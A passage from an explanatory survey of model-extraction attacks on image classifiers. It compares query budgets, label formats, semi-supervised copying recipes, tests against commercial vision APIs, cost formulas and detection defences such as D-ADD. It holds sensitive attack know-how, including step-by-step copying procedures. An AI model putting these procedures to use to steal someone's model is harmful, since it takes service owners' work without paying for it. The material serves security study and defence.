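Oliynyk and colleagues report an attack's queries per image in the victim's training set, because a number of queries that is large for one task may be small for another. The table gives this ratio for five attacks.

| Attack and victim | Queries | Answer | Victim's training images | Queries per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat CNN, objects | 3.4 million | Hard label | 45,000 | 76 |
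| Orekondy and colleagues, birds | 60,000 | Soft label | 6,000 | 10 |
| Pal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Hard label | 40,000 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | Soft label | 50,000 | 400 |
| Raj and colleagues, gallbladder scans | 5,000 | Hard label | At most 1,255 | At least 4 |

Raj and colleagues queried the gallbladder classifier 5,000 times, about four times the number of scans its owner had. They stress that this budget is small compared with attacks that need millions of queries. Of the attacks in the table, only the one by Pal and colleagues used fewer pictures than the classifier's owner did.

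These numbers count the queries researchers sent, which may be far more than they needed. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a copy may stop improving long before the last query, and that papers rarely give enough detail to work out when. Copycat CNN, for example, used every photograph the Brazilian group had collected, so 3.4 million is only an upper limit on how many its copies needed.

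The 20 million queries have a different cause. Truong and colleagues assumed an attacker with no photographs at all, who has to make the pictures. A network called a generator turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains it to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, and trains the copy to remove the disagreement. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the victim's answer changes with the pixels. The attacker can't look inside the victim, so they send an image x twice, the second time with a tiny change in a random direction u, and estimate the gradient of the disagreement f as

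g = d · (f(x + εu) − f(x)) / ε · u

where d is the number of pixel values and ε is 0.001. If the attacker tries m directions per image, and takes five training steps with the copy for each step with the generator, the share of queries that trains the copy is

r = 5 / (5 + m + 1)

This is 71% with one direction and 31% with ten. The rough estimate was good enough. The copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

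After 20 million queries with one direction, the copy's accuracy was 88.1%, or 0.92 of the victim's, and after 30 million it was 89.9%. On house numbers, the copy reached 0.99 of the victim's accuracy after only 2 million queries. The same researchers got 93.5% on CIFAR-10 by sending photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 images, so an attacker without photographs needs far more queries. Attacks that generate their images can fail when they make fewer queries. Raj and colleagues gave Dual Students, a later attack of this kind, 500,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy's accuracy was 12.9%, barely better than guessing.

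### How accuracy rises with the budget

In Pal and colleagues' experiments with randomly chosen photographs, each extra query added less agreement as the number of queries grew. The table below gives the increase in agreement, in percentage points, per 10,000 additional hard labels. The last column averages over the 70,000 queries between the largest budget and the entire pool.

| Victim | From 10,000 to 20,000 | From 20,000 to 30,000 | From 30,000 to 100,000 |
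|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| GTSRB | 11.8 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The gains from extra queries start to shrink early, but they nearly stop only for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 100,000 halved the copy's disagreement with the victim, from 36% of test images to 18%. For traffic signs, the same increase reduced disagreement from 32% to 9%.

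When Yang and colleagues ran the Knockoff Nets attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy's accuracy levelled off only beyond a million queries. They attributed the limit to the victim's own accuracy and to the size and variety of the query pool. The behaviour they had planted in the victim as a watermark appeared in the copy 31% of the time after 200,000 queries and more than 90% of the time after a million, which suggests that a copy continues to acquire the victim's more unusual behaviours well after it has learned the main task.

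The point where the curve flattens depends heavily on the pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 97.1% accuracy, using hard labels and a pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives the copy's accuracy for three sources of pictures, all showing the victim's ten classes.

| Images sent | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 88.7% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
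| CINIC-10 (same classes, another collection) | 73.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 73.8% |

Querying with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a better copy than querying with 45,000 generated ones. An attacker using generated images could have stopped at 5,000 and lost less than 2 points. Oliynyk and colleagues did not include unrelated photographs, so the table doesn't show when adding more of them would stop improving the copy much.

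A real attacker would have trouble seeing any of this, because they have no test images from the task. They can only hold back some of their own queries and check how often the copy and the victim agree on them. With 45,000 generated pictures, agreement was 97.5% on the held-back queries but 74.0% on real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10, the check underestimated agreement, giving 83.5% compared with 91.8% on the real images. An attacker using generated pictures would therefore think the copy was good enough, and one using CINIC-10 might pay for more answers than they needed.

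### What a shortened answer leaves out

Orekondy and colleagues sent an ImageNet photograph to their indoor-scene classifier, which returned probabilities of 0.38 for "casino", 0.35 for "airport interior" and 0.05 for "bowling alley", with the remainder spread over 64 other classes. With a hard label, the attacker would have seen only "casino" and not known that "airport interior" scored almost as high. The two largest probabilities would have been enough to show this, and rounding to two decimals would have changed almost nothing.

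The effect was measured on the Caltech256 victim. In the top-k versions, the service keeps the k largest probabilities and sets the others to zero.

| What the service returns | Accuracy compared with a copy trained on full answers |
|---|---|
| Top class only | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Two largest probabilities | 0.91 |
| Five largest probabilities | 0.96 |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

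Orekondy and colleagues report these figures as shares of the "original performance", which most likely means the performance of the copy trained on complete answers. If it meant the victim's accuracy, training on rounded answers would have produced a better copy than training on complete answers to ImageNet photographs, which achieved 0.96.

An owner therefore gains little from hiding the small probabilities or trimming decimals, at least against an attacker with photographs. Rounding would probably do more harm to the attack by Truong and colleagues. That attack depends on tiny differences between the answers to two nearly identical images, and rounding would often erase them. The attack also uses the small probabilities to recover the logits. Each ln p_k equals the logit z_k minus a number that is the same for every class. Because the victim's logits average almost exactly zero, subtracting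 the mean of the ln p_k values from each one gives back z_k. When Truong and colleagues skipped this subtraction, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 copy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

Pal and colleagues compared hard and soft labels with a budget of 10,000 queries. The table shows agreement for the best selection method in each case, along with their best results with 30,000 hard labels.

| Victim | 10,000 hard labels | 10,000 soft labels | 30,000 hard labels |
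|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.5% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| GTSRB | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% |

The last two columns differ by about 1 point or less on all four tasks, so in these experiments one soft label was about as useful as three hard ones.

That exchange rate can't hold for every classifier. In the Caltech256 test, hard labels lowered the copy's accuracy by 16% to 24% at every query budget that Orekondy and colleagues tried, so sending more photographs did not close the gap. With 256 classes, a soft label contains 255 independent numbers, compared with nine for CIFAR-10, so a hard label discards far more information. With enough hard labels, a copy can still come close to the original's accuracy. The Brazilian group's copy of a classifier for 101 kinds of human action reached a relative accuracy of 0.967 with about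 3 million of them.

### Two conflicting results for hard labels

Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five victims and trained two copies of each victim, one on the full probabilities and the other on only the top class for each photograph. They found that accuracy fell much more with only the top class than Orekondy and colleagues had found.

| Victim | Classes | Copy from soft labels | Copy from hard labels | Hard divided by soft |
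|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

Part of the disagreement on Caltech256 comes from dividing by different accuracies. Atli and colleagues divide by the victim's accuracy and report 0.56, while Orekondy and colleagues appear to divide by the accuracy of the soft-label copy. Dividing by the soft-label copy's accuracy raises Atli and colleagues' result to 0.61, still well below 0.76.

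The paper explains this by saying that hard labels hurt the copy more when there are many classes, and it describes the loss on the other three victims as low or zero. The table only partly supports this, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and lost 17.5 points, while traffic signs have 43 and lost less than one.

These soft-label copies did unexpectedly worse than those in the group's first experiment. Using the earlier 72.2% for Caltech256 and 70.9% for birds as the baseline would make the fall from hard labels even steeper (0.58 and 0.25), so the weaker baselines don't explain the disagreement. But the weaker baselines suggest that something went wrong with the training in the second experiment, as do results from other groups. All the copies below learned from hard labels for randomly chosen pictures.

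| Source | Hard labels | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | 5,000 | 39.8% | 14.7% | 65.9% |
| Jindal and colleagues | 30,000 | 59.0% | 33.8% | 75.6% |
| Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | 41.9% | 18.0% | 53.6% |

Atli and colleagues trained copies on 100,000 answers, but these were barely better than the copies Raj and colleagues trained on 5,000, and their CIFAR-10 copy was 12 points worse. The victims and training settings differed, but it is hard to believe that 95,000 extra answers made no difference. The copies may have memorised the hard labels. Jindal and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the version of the copy that did best on held-back answers, whereas Atli and colleagues describe training for a fixed 100 passes through the data. This can't fully explain the gap, since Orekondy and colleagues also trained for 100 passes.

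Orekondy and colleagues don't say which pool of images they used when they tested shortened answers. If it was the one that included the victim's own training images, many of the hard labels would have been correct for the pictures, and the copy would have lost less by learning from them.

The copies made by Jindal and colleagues offer a rough check, because their queries certainly came from ImageNet. Their 59.0% on Caltech256 is 0.78 of what Orekondy and colleagues got with 60,000 soft labels from ImageNet. That ratio is within the disputed range of 0.76 to 0.84, even though Jindal and colleagues used fewer queries. For birds, the same calculation gives 0.50. So a loss of about a fifth on Caltech256 looks more credible than two fifths, and the loss on birds does seem severe, though smaller than Atli and colleagues found.

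It is less certain why hard labels are so much worse for copying the bird classifier. One possible reason is that most ImageNet photographs show no bird, so the victim often gives none of the 200 species a high probability. For one such photograph, it gave probabilities of 0.32 for Lincoln's sparrow, 0.06 for song sparrow and 0.05 for tree sparrow. A hard label would include only Lincoln's sparrow, losing the hint that the picture looks somewhat like sparrows in general.

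For traffic signs, the number of queries seems to explain why two studies found different benefits from soft labels. Soft labels improved Pal and colleagues' copy by 14 points with 10,000 queries, but barely improved Atli and colleagues' copy with 100,000. With 100,000 hard labels, the two groups' copies scored nearly the same (91.4% agreement and 91.6% accuracy), so hard labels apparently work about as well as soft labels on this task once there are enough of them.

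Commercial services usually return something in between. At the time of Atli and colleagues' paper, Clarifai returned ten labels with scores, and Google's service returned up to 20 labels out of more than 10,000. Atli and colleagues expected such limits to weaken the attack. The result for the five largest probabilities on Caltech256 suggests that the limits could weaken it only modestly if the returned labels hold most of the probability.

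### Learning from pictures the attacker never sent

An attacker with 5,000 queries and a million photographs leaves nearly all of the photographs unqueried. Several hard-label methods try to use these remaining photographs by having the copy label them, an approach called semi-supervised learning.

QueryWise, the method that Raj and colleagues developed for medical images, uses three networks:

1. The attacker sends 5,000 images, holds back a tenth of the answers for checking, and trains an ordinary copy on the rest. This copy is the anchor, and its weights stay fixed from now on.
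2. The attacker creates a student, which starts from ImageNet weights, and a teacher, which starts from the anchor's weights.
3. On images that the attacker has sent, the student learns from the victim's hard label and from the anchor's probabilities.
4. On images that the attacker has not sent, the student learns from the probabilities of the teacher and the anchor, but only if the anchor's highest probability is above 0.95. It skips the others.
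5. After each batch of images, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's. When training ends, the attacker keeps the student as the copy.

In the settings that Raj and colleagues used, the losses for the two kinds of image are

L_sent = 0.6 · CE(victim) + 0.4 · KD(anchor)

L_unsent = 0.5 · KD(teacher) + 0.5 · KD(anchor)

and training minimises their sum. CE is the cross-entropy against the hard label. KD is the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and another network's, after softening both at a temperature of 1.5, multiplied by 1.5². Raj and colleagues also adjust the student's logits so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

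Suppose the anchor gives an unsent photograph 0.97 for dog, 0.02 for cat and 0.01 for truck. The photograph passes the threshold, and its softened target is about 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04. The fox photograph does not pass because its score for dog is 0.70.

The unsent images provide no new information about the victim, since it never classified them. They do let the student train on more varied pictures, with targets that restore information missing from the hard labels about which classes resemble each other. The student can also learn the anchor's confident mistakes. The slow-moving teacher is meant to keep the student from adjusting too much to any one batch, while still letting it move away from the anchor.

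On the gallbladder scans, where about 10,800 frames were left over, QueryWise raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 copy from 66.4% to 71.3% with random queries. With K-center queries, accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 73.0%, but agreement rose from 68.9% to 80.3%. On a second medical task, recognising COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, the copy's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.9% with QueryWise, and the share of COVID-19 cases it recognised fell from 40% to 33%.

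Raj and colleagues also tried it on ordinary benchmarks, again with 5,000 hard labels. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

| Training and selection | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 80.6% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 33.4% |
| QueryWise, random | 80.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% | 45.2% | 14.7% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary, K-center | 71.9% | 72.8% | 68.0% | 44.7% | 18.6% | 40.4% |
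| QueryWise, K-center | 85.1% | 76.6% | 74.9% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 42.2% |

With random queries, QueryWise added 3 to 7 points on four tasks and nothing on digits or birds. The bird result is unsurprising, since an anchor that is right only 15% of the time provides little useful guidance. On CIFAR-10, QueryWise with 5,000 random queries came within 3 points of what Jindal and colleagues got from 30,000 with ordinary training, so the leftover pictures may have replaced many of the queries on that task.

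*Army of Thieves*, by Jindal and colleagues, ends with a simpler version of the idea, which relies on its five copies checking one another. Once the 30,000 queries are gone, the attacker does the following:

1. Run every unsent ImageNet photograph through all five copies, along with its mirror image.
2. Discard the photograph if mirroring changes the answer of more than one copy.
3. Keep it only if all five copies give the same class, each with a probability of at least 0.9, and take that class as its label. Stop at 100 photographs per class.
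4. Train the copies on heavily altered versions of these photographs together with the victim's real answers, in small steps so that they don't forget what they have learned.

This added between 0.1 and 2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered the result by about 2 points on Caltech256. On birds, one version of the attack gained half a point and the other lost 2.5. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to class imbalance. The five copies mostly reach confident agreement on classes that were already common among the victim's answers, so the extra training repeats what the copies have already learned and reduces the rare classes' share of the training data.

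Black-Box Dissector, a 2022 attack, also has the copy label pictures that were never sent as queries, after randomly erasing parts of them. Its results vary widely between studies. With 30,000 queries, Jindal and colleagues list it at 80.5% on CIFAR-10, 5 points above choosing queries at random, but at only 14.3% on CIFAR-100, where random choice gave 43.0%. With 5,000 queries, Raj and colleagues found it worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and much worse on MNIST. Methods that train a copy on its own guesses evidently need the copy to be reasonably good already.

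### The best copies from hard labels

When the victim has many classes and the attacker queries it with unrelated photographs, the strongest hard-label results still come from choosing a better network and sending more queries. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate of Jindal and colleagues' five networks, an EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.6% by itself after 30,000 queries, or 0.95 of the victim's accuracy. All five networks together, with K-center added, reached 0.87 of the victim's accuracy on Caltech256 and 0.59 on birds. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence paper, cites an attack that reached about 93% of the victims' performance on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with hard labels, and up to 98% on MNIST.

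A large pretrained network can make up for having very few queries when the task is easy. With 5,000 hard labels and no semi-supervised training, Raj and Varma's largest transformer agreed with its CIFAR-10 victims on 73% to 94% of test images. QueryWise started from weaker networks and reached at most 75% agreement with the same number of queries.

Bird species remain the hardest case. The best hard-label copy in these experiments classified 45.9% of the test birds correctly, while Orekondy and colleagues had reached 68.0% with 60,000 soft labels for random ImageNet photographs.

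## Whether the attack pays and goes unnoticed on a real service

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers trained the victim themselves and could query it for free. A commercial service charges for each picture, may reject some, and can monitor what customers send. The first papers on copying with photographs each included one test on such a service.

### Microsoft's emotion classifier

Correia-Silva and colleagues used all 3.4 million ImageNet and COCO photographs from their local experiments to copy the Emotion API, which Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud platform. The API took a picture of a face and returned scores for a list of emotions. The cheaper of its two paid tiers required the customer to specify where the face was in the picture. Most of the photographs had no face, so the researchers marked the whole of every photograph as a face, and the service returned an emotion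 for each one.

The researchers put the price of labelling the photographs at $342.07, or ten cents per 1,000, and the time at just under four days, or ten photographs per second. The service also offered "contempt" as an answer but gave it to fewer than 60 photographs, so they dropped it and kept seven expressions.

They tested the API and three copies on the faces they had used to test their own facial-expression victim.

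| Network | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion API | 35.1% | – |
| Copy from unrelated photographs | 34.1% | 0.973 |
| Copy from a small set of faces | 35.4% | 1.008 |
| Copy from both | 34.8% | 0.992 |

A relative accuracy of 0.973 does not show that the copy behaves like the API, because the API itself did badly on this test. Guessing would score 14.3%. The score is an average over seven expressions, so a classifier that always recognized two of them, got a third right half the time and missed the other four would score about 36%. Two networks could therefore both reach 35% by recognizing different expressions. The rate of agreement between the copy and the API would have shown whether this happened, but Correia-Silva and colleagues did not report it here either.

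The API's answers were also much less useful for training than correct labels. In the local experiments, a network trained on the same small set of faces with their correct labels scored 82.5% on this test, while one trained on those faces with the API's answers scored 35.4%. The paper's suggestion that a classifier's answers may be worth more than correct labels clearly fails here. The API may have been much better on other kinds of faces, but if so, this test set could not show whether the copy was too.

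The test does show that a commercial service could answer millions of irrelevant pictures for a few hundred dollars.

### A facial-attribute service for $30

Orekondy and colleagues chose a popular, unnamed service that returns characteristics of each face in a picture, along with probabilities. The service returns nothing if it finds no face, so they sent it faces, either from CelebA, a collection of 220,000 pictures of celebrities, or from a set of 98,000 that they had cropped out of OpenImages photographs. They also knew what the service's answers meant, unlike the attacker in their main experiments.

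The copies reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance for about $30 in queries, enough for 15,000 to 30,000 pictures at the $1 to $2 per 1,000 that Orekondy and colleagues give as the usual price. The OpenImages faces gave the better copy, which reached 0.82 on test pictures from both collections. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of those faces.

They had no access to the service's test data, so they made test labels by collecting its answers for about 5,000 pictures and screening them by hand. Any wrong answer they missed counted as correct, both for the service and for a copy that repeated it. The score is therefore closer to a measure of agreement with the service than of accuracy, and a copy could lose points for being right where the service was wrong.

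This test used pictures of the right subject, so it provides no evidence about unrelated photographs. Its result differed from that of the Azure test because only one of the two services checked the face location that the customer supplied.

### Later tests on commercial services

Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, copied the emotion classifiers of Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They sent each service four fifths of a collection of faces, recorded the full scores it returned, and trained a copy from random weights. They then measured the copy's agreement with the service on the remaining fifth.

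| Faces sent | Approximate queries | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 3,000 | 77.8% | – | 73.6% |
| FER+ | 3,000 | 63.2% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| RAFDB | 12,000 | 63.5% | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| EXPW | 27,000 | 71.1% | 84.3% | 68.4% |

Agreement between the copy and the original differs more between companies than between photograph collections. Amazon's service has eight classes and the others have seven, which may have made Amazon's harder to copy. Liang and colleagues also suspect differences in training data and in how each company processes pictures and scores.

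Some of the agreement may arise because a few answers are common. If a service labels most faces happy or neutral, a copy that has learned very little can still agree with it often. With the Microsoft service and RAFDB, 256 queries were enough for 69% agreement, and the remaining 12,000 or so added only 15 points. In one experiment on Face++, copies trained on 512 and on 2,048 answers both agreed with the service on exactly 67.79% of the test faces, as would happen if both gave every face the same answer.

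High agreement on one collection did not always carry over to others. A copy of Amazon's service made with KDEF pictures, in which people had been told to exaggerate their expressions, agreed with the service on 77.8% of KDEF faces but on only 33% to 37% of the faces in the other three collections. The copy made with EXPW pictures agreed with the service on 57% to 67% of the faces in the other collections, and on FER+ it did better than the copy made with FER+ pictures. EXPW is also by far the largest of the four collections, so its size may matter as much as its variety.

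Several refinements that helped in the laboratory did little here. Choosing queries by K-center improved agreement with Microsoft's service by less than 1 point on RAFDB and lowered it on EXPW. Pretraining a ResNet-50 helped only slightly, whereas it had added tens of points in experiments with Caltech256 and CIFAR-10. The most likely reason is that these attackers had thousands of relevant pictures for only seven or eight classes. An attacker with unrelated photographs might still need the pretrained network.

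*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest price. The attacker first trains the copy on unlabelled pictures, so that it learns useful features before the first query, and then sends the service the pictures that the copy classifies with the least confidence. After 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16, the copy gave the same answer as Clarifai's indecent-picture detector on 95.1% of test pictures. The agreement is less informative than the price, because a filter of this kind may have as few as two answers, in which case guessing alone would give about 50% agreement, or more if one answer is much more common.

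Of the tests on face services, then, only the one on Azure used photographs that mostly showed something else.

### Whether services became harder to copy

Liang and colleagues also asked whether companies had improved their protection over time. They used HAPI, an archive of about 1.76 million queries to commercial services and the services' answers from 2020 to 2022, and trained copies on each year's answers to the same pictures.

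The archive contains only the top class and its score, so they had to fill in the rest. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes:

p_j = (1 − p_top) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of classes. If the service gave "happy" 0.70 out of seven expressions, each of the other six gets 0.05.

The largest change favoured the attacker. Between 2020 and 2021, agreement with Microsoft's service rose by 5.9 points on FER+, while the service's accuracy there rose by 3.0 points. On RAFDB and EXPW, agreement rose by about 1 point or less. Liang and colleagues think Microsoft had updated the classifier in a way that suited FER+ better, and that a more accurate classifier was easier to copy. They found no clear trend for the other companies and concluded that most had probably not added specific defences.

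That conclusion is reasonable for defences that change every answer, such as adding noise to the scores. But an archive of answers to ordinary face pictures can't show whether a service has a defence that starts only when a customer behaves suspiciously, or whether a company would have closed the account. Microsoft later withdrew its emotion classifier because of concerns about stereotyping and discrimination, not theft.

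Google's service described each emotion with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number, which might seem to protect it from copying. When Liang and colleagues rounded Amazon's scores in a similar way, agreement fell by 1.7 points on average. For Face++, agreement rose slightly on two collections and fell slightly on the other two.

### When copying costs less than labelling

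The query bills in these tests were small, but an attack pays only if it is cheaper than the alternatives. Shafran and colleagues compare it with building a classifier honestly. The attack saves money if

n · (l + c) > n_a · (p + c_a)

The left side is the owner's cost of collecting n training pictures at c each and labelling them at l each. The right side is the attacker's cost of collecting n_a pictures at c_a each and paying the service p for each answer.

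Labelling the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 would have cost $2,000 through Google's labelling service, which charged $35 per 1,000 for the first 50,000 and $25 per 1,000 after that. Amazon charged four cents each, or $2,400 in total. The totals include nothing for collecting the pictures, since anyone can find pictures of frogs and trucks on the internet.

An attacker who sends 20 million generated images, as Truong and colleagues did, saves money on a $2,400 labelling bill only if each answer costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. With 3,000 pictures from the victim's own distribution, the limit rises to $0.80 per answer. The middle rows of this table divide the same bill by the query budgets of two other attacks.

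| Attack | Queries | Highest price per 1,000 at which it saves money | Cost at $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the victim's training images | 3,000 | $800 | $3 |
| Knockoff Nets, random photographs | 60,000 | $40 | $60 |
| Copycat CNN | 3.4 million | $0.70 | $3,421 |
| Generated images | 20 million | $0.12 | $20,000 |

At ordinary prices, Knockoff Nets easily pays off, but the attack with generated images does not. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists $1,300 per million pictures for Amazon's image service and $1,500 for Google's, so 20 million queries would cost $26,000 to $30,000. Liang and colleagues add that commercial services reject images of random noise, which is an obstacle for attacks that begin with such images.

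At $1 per 1,000 queries, the attack in Copycat CNN would have cost more than labelling CIFAR-10, but at the ten cents that Azure charged, it would have cost far less.

### What the inequality leaves out

The comparison assumes that the copy is as good as the owner's classifier. Shafran and colleagues' own copy, trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the victim. An attacker with only 3,000 pictures has fewer than that and presumably gets a worse copy, so comparing that attacker's bill with the price of labelling all 60,000 is misleading.

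A fairer comparison is with paying people to label the same 3,000 pictures, which costs $120 at Amazon's price. The break-even price for copying then falls from $0.80 per answer to $0.04. A service that charges $1 to $2 per 1,000 answers is still 20 to 40 times cheaper than human labellers, so Shafran and colleagues' own figures don't support their suggestion that paying for labels may be a cost-effective alternative to copying. Their argument is stronger in absolute terms, because the attacker saves only about $115, which is hardly worth risking a lawsuit.

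Whether the attack pays also depends heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues mention a labelling company that charges $6 per picture. Labelling the bird classifier's 6,000 training photographs at that price would cost about $36,000, while 60,000 queries would still cost $60 to $120. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that medical pictures are an exception, since both the pictures and the labels are expensive.

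Shafran and colleagues list training as a third cost of building a model but leave it out of the formula, although it can matter for large networks. *Can't Steal?* (2022) compared the cost of copying and training an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into features without classifying them. Training one took 20 hours on a fast graphics processor and cost $58.68. Copying it took 37 minutes and cost $11.83, of which about $10 was for queries. The owner needed no labels, so the saving came entirely from computing time.

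Another omission is what the attacker plans to do with the copy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a customer may copy a classifier to stop paying for it. The comparison is then with future bills and not with labelling costs. If the customer has N more pictures to classify, copying pays when

N · p > n_a · p + T + N · r

where T is the cost of training the copy and r the cost of running it on one picture. Suppose the service charges $1 per 1,000, the attack takes 60,000 queries, training costs $10 and running the copy costs ten cents per 1,000. The attack then costs $70 and saves 90 cents on every 1,000 pictures, so it pays for itself after about 78,000. A shop that checks a few hundred pictures a month should keep paying. A website that checks a million a day would recover the cost within two hours, provided it could live with a less accurate classifier.

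None of these formulas includes the engineer's time, failed attempts, or the risk of being sued or cut off. The query bills are so low that these probably matter more to most attackers. The risk of being sued or cut off depends on whether the service notices the attack.

### Whether unrelated photographs stand out

Customers of a bird classifier normally send it photos of birds, so someone who sends photos of sofas and trucks should be easy to spot. Atli and colleagues built a filter to do this for each of their five victims. They took a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights, kept it fixed and trained a new final layer to distinguish the victim's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They then tested the filter on the victim's test images, standing in for honest customers' queries, and on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs, standing in for an attacker's.

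| Victim | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries let through |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic5 | 99% | 99% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| CUBS200 | 93% | 93% |
| Caltech256 | 63% | 56% |

The filter works well for specialized victims but badly for Caltech256, whose 256 kinds of object look much like those in ImageNet. A service using the filter to protect a Caltech256 classifier would flag 44% of its honest customers' pictures. When the attacker sent OpenImages photographs instead, the results stayed within 3 points, so the filter had learned more than features specific to ImageNet.

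The honest customers in this test were unusually easy to recognize, though, because their pictures came from the same collection as the victim's training images. Atli and colleagues also had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 and traffic sign pictures from thumbnails, so the filter may have partly learned to tell blurry pictures from sharp ones. If so, it could mistake a real customer with a good camera for an attacker.

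Even 93% accuracy is of limited use for judging single pictures, because most pictures come from honest customers. Suppose a bird service receives 100,000 pictures from honest customers and 1,000 from an attacker. The filter flags 930 of the attacker's pictures and 7,000 of the others, so about seven out of eight alarms are false. Judging whole accounts is far more reliable. Out of 100 pictures from one account, the filter would flag about 93 for the attacker and about 7 for a typical honest customer, and random variation would almost never make the two counts overlap.

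### When the attacker's pictures look like everyone else's

No filter of this kind can work against an attacker whose pictures resemble ordinary ones. Suppose that honest customers send pictures from the distribution P_V and the attacker from P_A. Whatever rule the filter uses,

(share of attack queries flagged) − (share of honest queries flagged) ≤ ½ Σ_x |P_A(x) − P_V(x)|

The right side measures how far the two distributions differ. It is 1 if they have no picture in common and 0 if they are identical. The left side was 0.86 for the bird victim and 0.19 for Caltech256. A better filter might have scored higher on Caltech256, but when the right side is 0, every filter flags the same share of the attacker's pictures as of everyone else's.

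This attacker worried Atli and colleagues most. They doubt that a service can solve the problem by limiting queries or by charging for 100,000 of them in advance, since either measure would also hurt honest customers. The sums in the commercial tests support this doubt, because an attack that costs $30 produces a bill like a small customer's.

Such an attacker also has little reason to send unrelated photographs. Shafran and colleagues gave attackers different shares of the CIFAR-10 training images and let them fill the rest of their query budget with other pictures. The other pictures improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them.

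The attacker still gains mainly labels from copying the victim. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same CIFAR-10 images using either the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the correct labels. All three were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. The victim's answers therefore save the attacker the cost of labelling, which is modest for everyday objects such as frogs and trucks but much larger where only experts can supply the labels.

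### A defence that judges accounts

*D-ADD* describes a recent defence that relies on unrelated pictures standing out, but judges the latest 16 or 32 queries from an account together. The service stores the average features of its training images for each class, and how much they vary. It then compares these with the account's recent queries in the same class:

d = ‖μ_train − μ_account‖² + tr(Σ_train + Σ_account − 2(Σ_train Σ_account)^½)

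The first term is the squared distance between the two averages, μ. The second compares the spreads, described by the covariance matrices Σ, and is zero if they match. The service averages d over the classes, giving more weight to those with more queries. If the result exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer.

The table gives the accuracy of copies made with Knockoff Nets against this defence and three earlier ones that also try to treat suspicious pictures differently.

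| Victim | Pictures sent | No defence | Best earlier defence | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.2% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 48.7% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 68.5% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 32.8% | 3.2% |
| 17 kinds of flower | Indoor scenes | 82.4% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

The defence reduced the copies almost to the level of guessing, while the victims lost less than half a point of accuracy. Without the defence, photographs of rooms yielded a copy of the flower classifier with 0.93 of its accuracy, which supports the view that unrelated pictures can be enough. The defence removed nearly all of that copy's accuracy. As with the hybrid victim, the false answers may have caused some of the drop by actively harming the copy.

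The defence assumes that honest customers' pictures are closer to the training images than an attacker's are. When the researchers used STL-10 pictures to represent honest customers of the CIFAR-10 classifier, and set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, the defence missed 3% to 6% of the attacker's queries, compared with 0.03% when the honest pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself. The defence also assumes that the service knows which queries come from the same customer, and the researchers list the use of multiple accounts as a weakness.

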